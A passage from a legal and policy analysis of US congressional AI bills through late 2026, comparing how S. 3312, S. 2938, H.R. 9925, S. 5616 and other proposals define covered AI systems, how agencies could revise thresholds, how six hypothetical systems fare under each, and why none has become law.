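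The procedure still has some value because it would give Congress a finished text from a department that had tested advanced systems, probably after companies and researchers had commented on it. But the Secretary is allowed, not required, to propose a definition. The nearest thing to a regular review is the Secretary's plan for permanent oversight, which must propose strategies that account for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. The Secretary must update the plan every year but could do so without ever suggesting a new number. S. 5616 is firmer because it requires the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress recommended changes at least every two years.

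### INS v. Chadha and lighter forms of control

S. 2938 could not have let a single chamber of Congress block the Secretary's definition, because the Supreme Court ruled out that arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, an immigration judge had suspended Jagdish Chadha's deportation, and the House canceled the suspension under a statute that allowed either chamber to do so. The Court held this "legislative veto" unconstitutional. It reasoned that Congress is legislating when it changes the rights or duties of people outside Congress, so both chambers must act and the president must have a chance to veto the result.

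A new definition of an advanced AI system changes people's duties, because it determines who has to give the Energy Department information and who can be fined at least $1 million a day. Under *Chadha*, Congress could not leave final approval of the definition to the Senate alone, to the Commerce Committee, or to a vote of both chambers that bypassed the president.

Congress can, however, let an agency change a definition but delay the change for a fixed period, which gives Congress time to pass a law blocking it. Congress set such a delay in a 1997 defense law that required exporters to notify the government before sending computers above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to certain countries. The president could change that threshold, but the new one took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress. By 2002 the threshold was 190,000 million, 95 times the original.

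The two procedures differ most when Congress does nothing. In that case, the 1997 law let the president's new figure stand, whereas S. 2938 would keep the threshold at 10^26. None of the main bills with a coverage test has become law since 2023, so Congress is more likely to do nothing than to act.

### Increases only under H.R. 9925

Under H.R. 9925, the Under Secretary may "by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the revenue and spending thresholds for the two upper tiers, but may not lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with its basis. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow".

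The criteria for using this power are much broader. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. Factors to consider include algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of developing models, inflation, and the effect on the companies concerned.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If better methods tripled the capability developers get from each operation, the Under Secretary would have to cut the threshold to about a third of its current level to keep covering equally capable models, but the bill does not authorize a reduction. A court would probably treat the criteria as guidance on when to approve an increase, not as a separate power to lower the threshold. The Under Secretary could at most leave the threshold at 10^26 and explain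 in the published review that it is too high.

Other factors support raising the thresholds. If chip rental prices halve, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million instead of $140 million, so more small firms can afford to cross the threshold. With inflation at 3% a year, $1 billion will buy in ten years what about $740 million buys now, so the spending test for a large frontier developer will cover smaller companies than the sponsors intended. But falling development costs can be a reason to lower the spending threshold. If a company can do for $500 million what used to take $1 billion, it may drop out of the large-developer tier without becoming any less dangerous.

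A new threshold would take effect no earlier than 180 days after the final rule and would apply only to obligations that arise after it takes effect. Such a delay usually gives companies time to prepare for new duties, but raising the threshold can only relieve them of duties. The delay and the efficiency criterion may be left over from a draft that allowed the threshold to be either raised or lowered. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider the effect on entities subject to "sections 5 and 6". This may be a mistake for sections 4 and 5, which contain the reporting and verification duties.

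It is unclear whether the Under Secretary could reverse a mistaken increase. If one regulation raised the compute threshold to 5 × 10^26 and a later one set it at 2 × 10^26, the new figure would still exceed the statute's 10^26, so the later regulation would arguably still be an "increase". On that reading, the Under Secretary could return to 10^26 but not go below it. But the review clause covers only whether an increase is warranted, which suggests that the thresholds can never come down.

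Raising the compute threshold has larger effects than raising the revenue or spending threshold. A company that falls below either of those moves to a lower tier and keeps the basic duties, but a company whose models all fall below the compute threshold is no longer a frontier developer. It then has no continuing duties, and the Secretary of Commerce can't issue an emergency order against it. If Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3 is right, a threshold of 5 × 10^26 would exclude that model.

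H.R. 9925 takes its definition of a frontier model from California's SB 53 but not that law's method for revising it. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions to the legislature each year, and the department can recommend raising or lowering the computing threshold.

### Infrastructure under S. 3312

The Senate substitute for S. 3312 lists the fields it covers in the statute, so adding a field such as legal services to the high-impact decisions would take an act of Congress. The exception is critical infrastructure, where coverage depends on a determination by the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary could include a pipeline or leave out a small water plant, but could not add a hospital, because healthcare is not one of the bill's six critical infrastructure sectors.

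Both versions of Thune's bill take their definition of critical infrastructure from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which covers assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The original text would have left each operator to judge whether its own plant qualified. The substitute leaves that judgment to an official, which should make the decisions more consistent.

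The substitute sets no deadline or procedure for the determination. Under a literal reading, no control system could be critical-impact on this ground until the Secretary made that determination. Homeland Security already keeps lists of critical infrastructure for other purposes and could argue that those count. At least one, dating from a 2013 executive order on cybersecurity, is confidential, so a software developer could not check whether a customer's plant was on it.

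### The proposals of December 2026

The SAFE AI Act discussion draft came out on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, a day before Schiff announced the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues compared both with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act on December 4. They describe what each regulator could do to a covered model but mention no procedure for changing which models are covered. They also don't say whether Trahan kept the increase-only clause.

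Rep. Sara Jacobs's office quotes her as saying that the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes". She may be referring to companies' duties rather than to which companies are covered. Under the draft, CAISI could require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and could tighten those bounds as AI improved without changing any definition. Tighter bounds could matter more to a covered company than a new threshold, but they would not affect a company outside the definition, however capable its models became.

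### Vague terms after Loper Bright

An agency can also change a definition in practice by reinterpreting it, but it has had less room to do so since 2024. For forty years, under the *Chevron* decision, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now have to find the best reading themselves. They can give weight to an agency's expertise but don't have to follow its view.

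S. 2938 leaves "substantially modifies" undefined and does not authorize the Energy Department to define it. If the department published guidance saying that retraining a model with less than 1% of its original compute did not count, firms would know how officials meant to enforce the law, but a court could still reject that reading. Under *Chevron*, the department could have revised its reading as training methods changed. After *Loper Bright*, once the Supreme Court has settled what the phrase means, only Congress can change it.

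The court's task changes when a statute expressly authorizes an agency to define a term or fill in details. Under *Loper Bright*, the court then checks that the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons for its choice. H.R. 9925 makes such a delegation by giving the Under Secretary 180 days to set criteria for a "substantial modification" of a frontier model. A rule that counted a new color scheme as a substantial modification would not survive, but one that counted the ability to control a web browser probably would, because the statutory definition includes new features that call for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk.

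The bill has no similar delegation for "loss of control", so a court would decide what that means. The Under Secretary may write rules on the format and procedure of incident reports, but that power does not extend to deciding which incidents companies must report. S. 3312 expressly delegates the determination of critical infrastructure to Homeland Security, but it would likewise leave the meaning of "significant risk" to the courts.

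The Under Secretary also could not use the broad criteria in H.R. 9925 to lower the compute threshold. The bill clearly says "increase," and since West Virginia v. EPA, a 2022 decision on power plant emissions, the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic importance.

### Fixed numbers or agency discretion

The best argument for a fixed threshold is predictability. A start-up planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations can tell its investors that H.R. 9925 will not cover the model unless Congress changes the law. If an official could lower the threshold, the start-up might learn about its duties only after it had spent the money.

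An agency can usually act faster than Congress, but still slowly compared with AI development. Rulemaking with public comment often takes a year or more, and H.R. 9925 adds at least 180 days. A rule proposed in January 2027 might take effect in mid-2028, when developers would be training very different models.

Discretion also gives companies something to lobby for. Regulated companies know the most about their models and can afford to file long comments, so an agency may come to see the problem as they do. The increase-only power makes this worse, because officials can only make changes that relieve companies. The few developers in the top tier would have a strong reason to seek a higher spending threshold, and if they failed, the threshold would at worst stay the same. Something similar may have happened with the computer export limit. In 2002, congressional auditors found that the government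 had not adequately justified its latest increase. Companies can lobby Congress over a fixed number too, but they have to persuade both chambers.

An agency that can move thresholds in either direction could overreach. One administration could lower the compute threshold to 10^23 and bring in many small firms, and the next could raise it to 10^28 and exempt everyone. The Constitution requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The criteria in H.R. 9925 would probably satisfy that test, but the agency could still justify a wide range of thresholds under them.

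The value of letting officials change a definition depends on which mistakes are worse. Under H.R. 9925, missing a dangerous model would be far worse than covering a harmless one, but officials could correct only the second mistake. Covering a harmless model is a more serious mistake under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, so a power to raise the threshold quickly would be more valuable there.

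Congress could avoid most of this argument over the dollar thresholds by using a formula to adjust them. In 2000, Congress set the main threshold for reporting mergers to antitrust agencies at $50 million and tied it to the size of the economy from 2005. By 2025, annual adjustments had brought it to $126.4 million without a new law or a policy decision by an agency. A compute threshold is harder to index because researchers have no agreed measure of algorithmic efficiency.

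A limited power to change the definition would suit the compute threshold better. Congress could let the Under Secretary set the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, with a 180-day wait before any change took effect so that Congress could pass a law to stop it. A firm training models with 5 × 10^24 operations would know that no regulation could lower the threshold enough to cover it, and a firm using 5 × 10^25 would have six months' warning.

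## Six systems tested against the definitions

The six hypothetical systems below illustrate how the definitions differ across four texts: S. 3312 as the committee reported it, S. 2938, H.R. 9925 as introduced, and S. 5616.

1. The in-house model is a general language model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its laboratory gives nobody else access, and employees use it to write software for the company's products.
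2. The hacking model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, mostly on the answers of a larger model. It is good at cyberattacks, and customers can pay to use it.
3. The hiring tool is a small program that screens job applicants for an employer.
4. The grid controller is a small model that controls part of a power grid.
5. The start-up's model is an adapted version of an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The start-up used another 10^23 to fine-tune it for programming, and sells access to it.
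6. The foreign model took more than 10^26 operations to train. A company with no office in the United States published the weights, and Americans download them.

In the table, "covered" means that the system meets the bill's definition on the most natural reading and that someone has a duty as a result. "Unclear" means that the answer depends on missing facts or on wording that a court could read either way.

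| System | S. 3312 | S. 2938 | H.R. 9925 | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In-house model | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| 2. Hacking model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 3. Hiring tool | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 4. Grid controller | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 5. Start-up's model | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |
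| 6. Foreign model | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |

### The in-house model

This laboratory never deploys its model as S. 2938 defines deployment, because it gives no access "outside the custody of the developer". The bill still covers the model, because the duty to take part in testing starts earlier, with "taking steps to initiate a training run". The ban on deployment would not affect the laboratory, so only the daily fine could make it take part.

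H.R. 9925 covers foundation models "made available or used" in commerce, and the word "used" extends that to the in-house model. The requirements depend on the developer's size. A very large developer's verification organization must assess the risks of both internal use and release. Under the House text, a large developer may not "develop" or "operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and the penalty is $10,000 a day.

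A laboratory in the lowest tier doesn't have to register, and it doesn't have to produce a transparency report until it deploys a model. The government might therefore first learn of a model from an incident report. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend internal use for up to 45 days with a provisional order and then for renewable periods of 90 days, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations, but only after learning that the model exists. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends extending the registry to the lowest tier, and points out that the most capable models at any moment are the ones running inside laboratories.

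The result under S. 5616 depends on who counts as a user, because a covered model must be "accessible to users in the United States". If employees count, the laboratory must follow federal standards for adversarial testing during development and for protecting the model's weights. If only customers count, it doesn't have to follow them until it decides to sell the model. The first reading fits the bill's purpose better, since a thief gains as much from the weights of an unreleased model as from those of a released one.

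Under S. 3312, this model could become high-impact if the laboratory used it to reject job applicants, because the bill's definition of "deployer" includes an entity that uses a system internally.

### The hacking model

None of the four bills covers this model. S. 5616 lists "cyber capabilities" in its definition, but a model designed for that field must also exceed 10^26 operations, because the definition joins the two conditions with "and".

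Under S. 2938, the small model could exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations only if the larger model's training counted too. Suppose the larger model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and another 10^25 to write the answers. Adding the 10^25 to the small model's own training gives only 3 × 10^25. Including the larger model's training would bring the total above the threshold, but "was trained using" more naturally refers to the training of the model being classified.

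Under H.R. 9925, two models of the same size and skill could get opposite results depending on how the developer made them. The bill counts the compute used for a "preceding foundation model" that the developer modifies. If the developer had made the small model by pruning the larger one (deleting its less useful parameters and retraining the rest), the original 3 × 10^26 operations would count. Here the developer trained a new model on the larger one's answers, so those operations don't count.

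The emergency power in H.R. 9925 narrows this gap slightly. An order against the larger model also applies to models trained "in substantial part" on its outputs, but only if they were developed after the Secretary served the order. The order also binds only the named developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act in concert with them. It would not normally bind a rival that bought ordinary access to the larger model and trained on its answers.

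Even the distillation clause that New York legislators removed from the RAISE Act might not have covered this model. At the chip price used earlier, the model cost about $28 million to train, well above the clause's $5 million minimum. But the act applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), so it would not have covered a firm whose only large expense was this model.

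California's SB 53 has the same problem as H.R. 9925. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) suggests that officials may need to count the larger model's compute. That would cover the hacking model. It would also cover a phone keyboard's word predictor trained on a frontier model's answers, unless the rule had a minimum size.

S. 3312 applies only if someone uses the model in a listed field. Read literally, that includes criminal use, so a ransomware gang that used the model to take over a power station's controls would have to do a risk assessment at least 30 days beforehand.

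### The hiring tool and the grid controller

The result for the hiring tool is unclear even though S. 3312 lists employment among its high-impact fields. If the tool only ranks applicants for a recruiter, it probably falls outside the definition, like the landlord's scoring program.

If the hiring tool rejects people by itself, whether S. 3312 covers it will usually depend on whether it violates their rights, since hiring software rarely endangers safety. Suppose it passes 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% that federal guidelines from 1978 used as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The employer could still defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires. A court might not settle whether the tool violates federal law, and therefore whether S. 3312 covers it, until years after the first report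 was due.

The three compute tests exclude the hiring tool because it is small. But many vendors now build such products on large models, and S. 2938 defines an AI system to include a "program, or tool". A vendor that wrote screening software around a rented frontier model would arguably have produced an advanced system. The Energy Department could then ask the vendor for the model's weights, which it has never had. The vendor's best answer is that only the model was trained, not the software around it.

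The grid controller's result depends on whether the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined that this part of the grid is critical infrastructure, and on who runs the controller. The operator matters because the U.S. Senate text imposes duties only on a "nongovernmental organization". Los Angeles gets its electricity from a city department, while Southern California Edison, an investor-owned company, serves many of the surrounding cities. If both ran the same controller, only the company would have to assess it.

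### The start-up's fine-tuned model

The model the start-up downloaded is an advanced system under S. 2938. The start-up becomes its developer if it "substantially modifies" the model, a phrase the bill doesn't define. The fine-tuning used one two-thousandth as much compute as the original training, but it may have changed what the model is good at. The start-up might also qualify as a developer because it "owns" or "produces" the adapted version. An open license usually permits people to use a model without transferring ownership of it, though the start-up could still own its changes. At the same chip price, the fine-tuning cost about $140,000, while the minimum fine is $1 million for each day of a violation.

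Other drafters have been more specific. S. 3312 treats anyone who trains a system "using new data" as a deployer, however little training that takes. The California Assembly described a version of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, that covered fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, 300 times what this start-up used. That rule would clearly have excluded the start-up's model, but it would also have exempted a firm that used little compute to train an open model to design pathogens.

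Under H.R. 9925, the adapted model is a frontier model, but the start-up may not be a frontier developer, because it is unclear whose compute counts. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a developer as any entity that has trained "such a model". This slightly favors including the start-up, because fine-tuning is a kind of training and the summary mentions no minimum contribution.

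Curl sees a problem under California's similar wording whether or not the original compute counts. If it counts, Airbnb could become a frontier developer by adapting Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. If it doesn't, companies could offer products close to the frontier with little oversight. Counting the original compute also requires a figure the start-up may not have, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen. Curl would count the total but limit the definition to companies with a substantial AI development business. H.R. 9925 has spending tests that could set this limit, but it applies them only to the upper tiers.

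The conflicting uses of "substantial modification" in H.R. 9925 don't affect this start-up, because the compute rule lists fine-tuning separately. California's clause, in the copy on Counsel Stack, uses "other material modifications" instead.

If the Secretary issued an emergency order suspending the original model, the order would also apply to versions made by fine-tuning it. But the order would probably not bind a start-up that had downloaded the weights a year earlier, so it could apply to the start-up's version without requiring the start-up to do anything. The Secretary could name the start-up in a separate order only if the start-up was itself a frontier developer.

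S. 5616 is the clearest of the bills on this case and perhaps the harshest. It refers to a model's "total quantity of compute power", and its definition of a developer includes a person who "fine-tunes" a covered model. The start-up would have to run the federal evaluation before release and could then wait up to 90 days for a review, even though the fine-tuning might have taken only an afternoon on a large cluster. The bill also states that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". The start-up's best hope is that the bill defines a covered model as "a type of artificial intelligence model", which might let several versions of the same model share one evaluation.

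### The foreign open-weight model

S. 5616 is also the clearest on jurisdiction. A model qualifies if users in the United States can access it, and the duties apply to any "person", regardless of nationality. The bill defines "foreign person" separately and uses the term for checks on customers who buy chips or cloud computing, but not to exempt foreign developers.

S. 2938 and H.R. 9925 rely on "interstate or foreign commerce" instead. American courts presume that a federal statute doesn't govern conduct abroad unless Congress clearly provides for it. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce did not overcome that presumption. The company trained its model abroad, but officials could argue that it released the model to people in the United States. S. 2938 supports that argument because its definition of "deploy" includes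 releasing an open-source system. H.R. 9925 is harder to apply because the developer must be "operating in" commerce, which a company that gives its weights away and sells nothing to Americans could dispute.

Even if officials won this argument, they might gain little. Foreign courts generally don't enforce another country's fines, so a company with no American assets could ignore a penalty of $1 million a day. Nobody can recall copies Americans have already downloaded.

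Under both Senate bills, only a developer can "deploy" a model, and an American website that hosts the model's weights unchanged is probably not a developer. An American firm that fine-tunes the model is a developer under S. 5616 and may be one under S. 2938, so adding safety training could give a firm duties it would have avoided by running the model unchanged. S. 5616 could also yield some information from American chip sellers and cloud providers, but not if the foreign company used its own country's chips and data centers.

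Being covered by H.R. 9925 could protect the foreign company from other federal action, so a company that American fines can't reach might prefer to be covered. The bill allows federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through its emergency procedure. If the company counted as a frontier developer, officials could not use sanctions or import rules against its model on that ground, though they could cite another reason, such as espionage.

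### What each kind of test misses

The three compute tests miss the hiring tool and the grid controller, which are dangerous because of the decisions people leave to them. They also miss the hacking model, which has an ability that worries the sponsors but was trained with too little compute to qualify. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned about this kind of error, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

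The use test in S. 3312 misses the in-house model, the start-up's model and the foreign model because nobody has put them to a listed use. It also misses the hacking model because cybercrime is not on the list.

A law that covered any system meeting either the S. 3312 test or the S. 2938 test could reach five of the six, but only the in-house model would certainly be covered, because combining the two definitions doesn't make either one clearer. A law that required a system to meet both tests would cover none of the six as described.

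Even the broader law would not cover the hacking model. To cover it, a law would need to include a capability test, such as the "high-risk performance" trigger in H.R. 8094, or let officials add a model after testing it. Officials would first have to find the model, and a company that sells hacking tools has little reason to report it.

Most of the paperwork under a combined law would come from the use test. Only a few companies train models above 10^26 operations, while the United States has about six million employers. If 1% of them ran their own screening tools and those tools met the definition, the Commerce Department would receive 60,000 reports a year on hiring alone. The number would be lower if most employers subscribed to a vendor's service, because the vendor would file for all of them. A start-up that fine-tuned a frontier model to reject job applicants could have duties under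 both tests, owing reports to the Commerce Department and model weights to the Energy Department. Congress could avoid most of this paperwork by limiting the use test to physical infrastructure, but the law would no longer cover the hiring tool.

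## Why no such definition has become law

S. 3312, Senator Thune's use-based bill, got further than any other proposal with a coverage test. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on July 31, 2024, but took 140 days to report it to the full Senate. It then went on the Senate's calendar as No. 723, which made it eligible for a floor vote, but it lapsed without one when that Congress ended 16 days later.

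The later bills did not get as far. S. 2938 was still in the Commerce Committee in June 2026. The House referred H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, to two committees on July 23, and its record showed no further action by early September. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass his bill, also in the table, without a committee vote.

| Proposal | Furthest step | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
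| S. 3312 | Committee reported it, December 18, 2024 | Lapsed on January 3, 2025 |
| S. 5616 | Introduced December 19, 2024 | Lapsed on January 3, 2025 |
| S. 2938 | Referred to committee, September 29, 2025 | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote in September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 4, 2026 | Led to H.R. 9925 |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | Referred to two committees, July 23, 2026 | Trahan released a revision in November without Obernolte |
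| H.R. 9917, AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Lieu was still seeking support in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Text released September 23, 2026 | Lapses on January 3, 2027, unless enacted |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | Request for immediate passage, September 29, 2026 | Senator Ted Cruz objected |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2, 2026 | Sponsors still have to introduce it |
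| MONITOR Act | Announced December 3, 2026 | Lapses on January 3, 2027, unless enacted |

House committees approved eleven other AI bills in the summer of 2026, according to the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Congress has enacted narrower AI terms for the government's own use. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, restricts the Pentagon's use of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, directs the department to set up a committee to study artificial general intelligence, and calls for security requirements for its AI contractors. These provisions cover only what the Defense Department buys, runs or studies, so a company that sells the department nothing has no duty under them to test a frontier model or report on it.

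### The Senate talks of September 2026

For much of 2026, the most likely route to a law was an unpublished bill. Thune, who became Senate majority leader in January 2025, was writing it with Klobuchar and Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. Aides said it built on the bill that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

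The new bill, however, seems to use a different kind of coverage test. It would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would presumably not cover a landlord's screening program, which S. 3312 could have covered as high-impact. It was not public whether "most advanced" would depend on test results, training compute or an official list.

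Talks on the bill gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks. On September 10, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) still called it the most likely vehicle for action that year but described a dispute over how far it should go. On September 14, Thune said he hoped to reintroduce the bill soon, according to Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee would not act before the November election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said.

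The talks stalled despite unusual pressure to finish them. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said publicly that they feared their own products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for a vote on S. 2938. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Solender reported that Johnson had already signaled the House would not act on AI before the recess, and members were not due back until after Election Day.

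On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips committee and debate but fails if a single senator objects. The bill, which did not yet have a number, would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. It would have required frontier developers to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

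Cruz objected on the Senate floor. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and said Congress should not legislate on AI hastily or without both parties. None of these reasons concerned which developers the bill would cover.

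### Preemption

Preemption is the best-documented obstacle, because people who opposed or blocked bills named it themselves. The fight over it began before the House drafts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, originally set at ten years, from a budget bill. The vote showed that there was little support for displacing state laws without replacing them with federal rules.

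Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft proposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models in exchange for federal duties on frontier developers. States could still regulate how people use or deploy AI. Trahan's office explained in a document that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

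Opponents attacked this part of the draft immediately. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI was already running advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but rejected its terms for preempting state laws, saying that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

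Steinhauser's complaint is partly about definitions. The draft had one coverage test for its federal duties and a much wider one for the state laws it would displace. A company that trained a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below the federal threshold and have no frontier duties. But states could not pass laws specifically regulating that model's development either, because the draft's ban on such laws covered AI models in general. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would preempt it. The developer of a model below the federal threshold could then have had no duty to post a summary and no federal duty in its place.

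A drafter could close this gap by preempting state laws only for models that the federal duties cover. California could then regulate any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That would satisfy few of the companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws, since most of them train models well below the threshold.

H.R. 9925 kept the three-year ban, which made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute and others signed a letter urging the Senate to set a strong minimum standard and let states go further (ARI, 2026).

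Leaving preemption out also loses votes, as Warner found when Cruz, whose committee handles these bills, objected to his. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, so even a bill that every Republican supported needed at least seven other senators. A sponsor who included preemption risked losing Democrats.

Preemption is only part of the explanation. Klobuchar, a Democrat, kept negotiating over the unpublished Senate bill even though it would have overridden state laws. According to Stan, the main dispute in those talks was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. She may have been willing to accept some preemption in return for strong enough testing, although she had not agreed to a final text.

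Unlike the main proposals before them, none of the three frontier bills under consideration in December would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. But Democrats wrote two of the three bills, and the third, the SAFE AI Act, has one Republican sponsor, so the shift is better evidence of what Democrats now want than of what 60 senators would accept. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte had not put his name on a version without the ban he had cosponsored.

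### Executive action in place of a law

President Trump has argued that Congress does not need to act because he can act himself. In a post on September 14, 2026, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The next day, Speaker Johnson put more weight on the companies themselves, saying, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate."

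The administration has used other measures in place of a statute. In June, days before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The same month, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and lists controls and audits the company should have. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", according to Roll Call.

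An agreement of this kind needs no coverage test, because it applies to whoever signs it. Officials can invite the companies they worry about without deciding whether a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is dangerous, or whether a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model is a developer. This makes executive action much faster than drafting a bill, but it leaves out any company that officials don't invite or that declines to sign, including a small firm with a dangerous specialized model.

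Outsiders also can't check an unpublished arrangement. In October, Democrats were still pressing the White House about an AI framework it had kept secret, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). If that framework covers some models and not others, a developer outside the arrangement can't tell whether its next model will be covered.

Executive action seems to have reduced the pressure on Republican leaders to pass a law. After the September 29 meeting at the White House, Speaker Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles but committed only to further deliberation. That is good evidence that he would rather not legislate, and a speaker who doesn't want a bill can usually keep it off the House floor. The president's opposition also raises the number of votes a bill needs, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

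Yet some members draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Hawley said in September that he was glad the administration was already doing some testing "informally", but he wanted a law to ensure that it continued. The joint commitment states that "over time" it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations. By December, Hashim and colleagues had described the MONITOR Act's licensing regime as in effect a formal version of what the administration was already doing. A White House body called the SI Force had by then given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. As the executive branch asks more of companies, a statute would change less for them, and it becomes harder to argue that regulation would cripple the industry.

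The White House explanation also fits only one of the two Congresses. It does not explain why S. 3312 failed. Joe Biden was still president when that bill lapsed in January 2025, and his own order on AI had used the 10^26 threshold.

### Lobbying and Anthropic's draft

Companies and advocacy groups were active. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call at the end of September that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce talks. So at least one company the bill would have covered wanted the talks to continue, though it might not have accepted their outcome.

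Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the June House draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Such mixed opposition is harder for sponsors to handle than opposition from one side. For example, deleting the ban on state laws would have pleased ARI, but it would also have removed the draft's main benefit for companies that wanted one national rule.

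Anthropic wrote its own bill and had been circulating it in Congress when Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. The company has supported regulation for years and recommends a lower compute threshold than H.R. 9925 sets. Even so, safety advocates called its draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Their two main complaints about enforcement were that evaluators would need no license, whereas H.R. 9925 requires the largest developers to hire licensed ones, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

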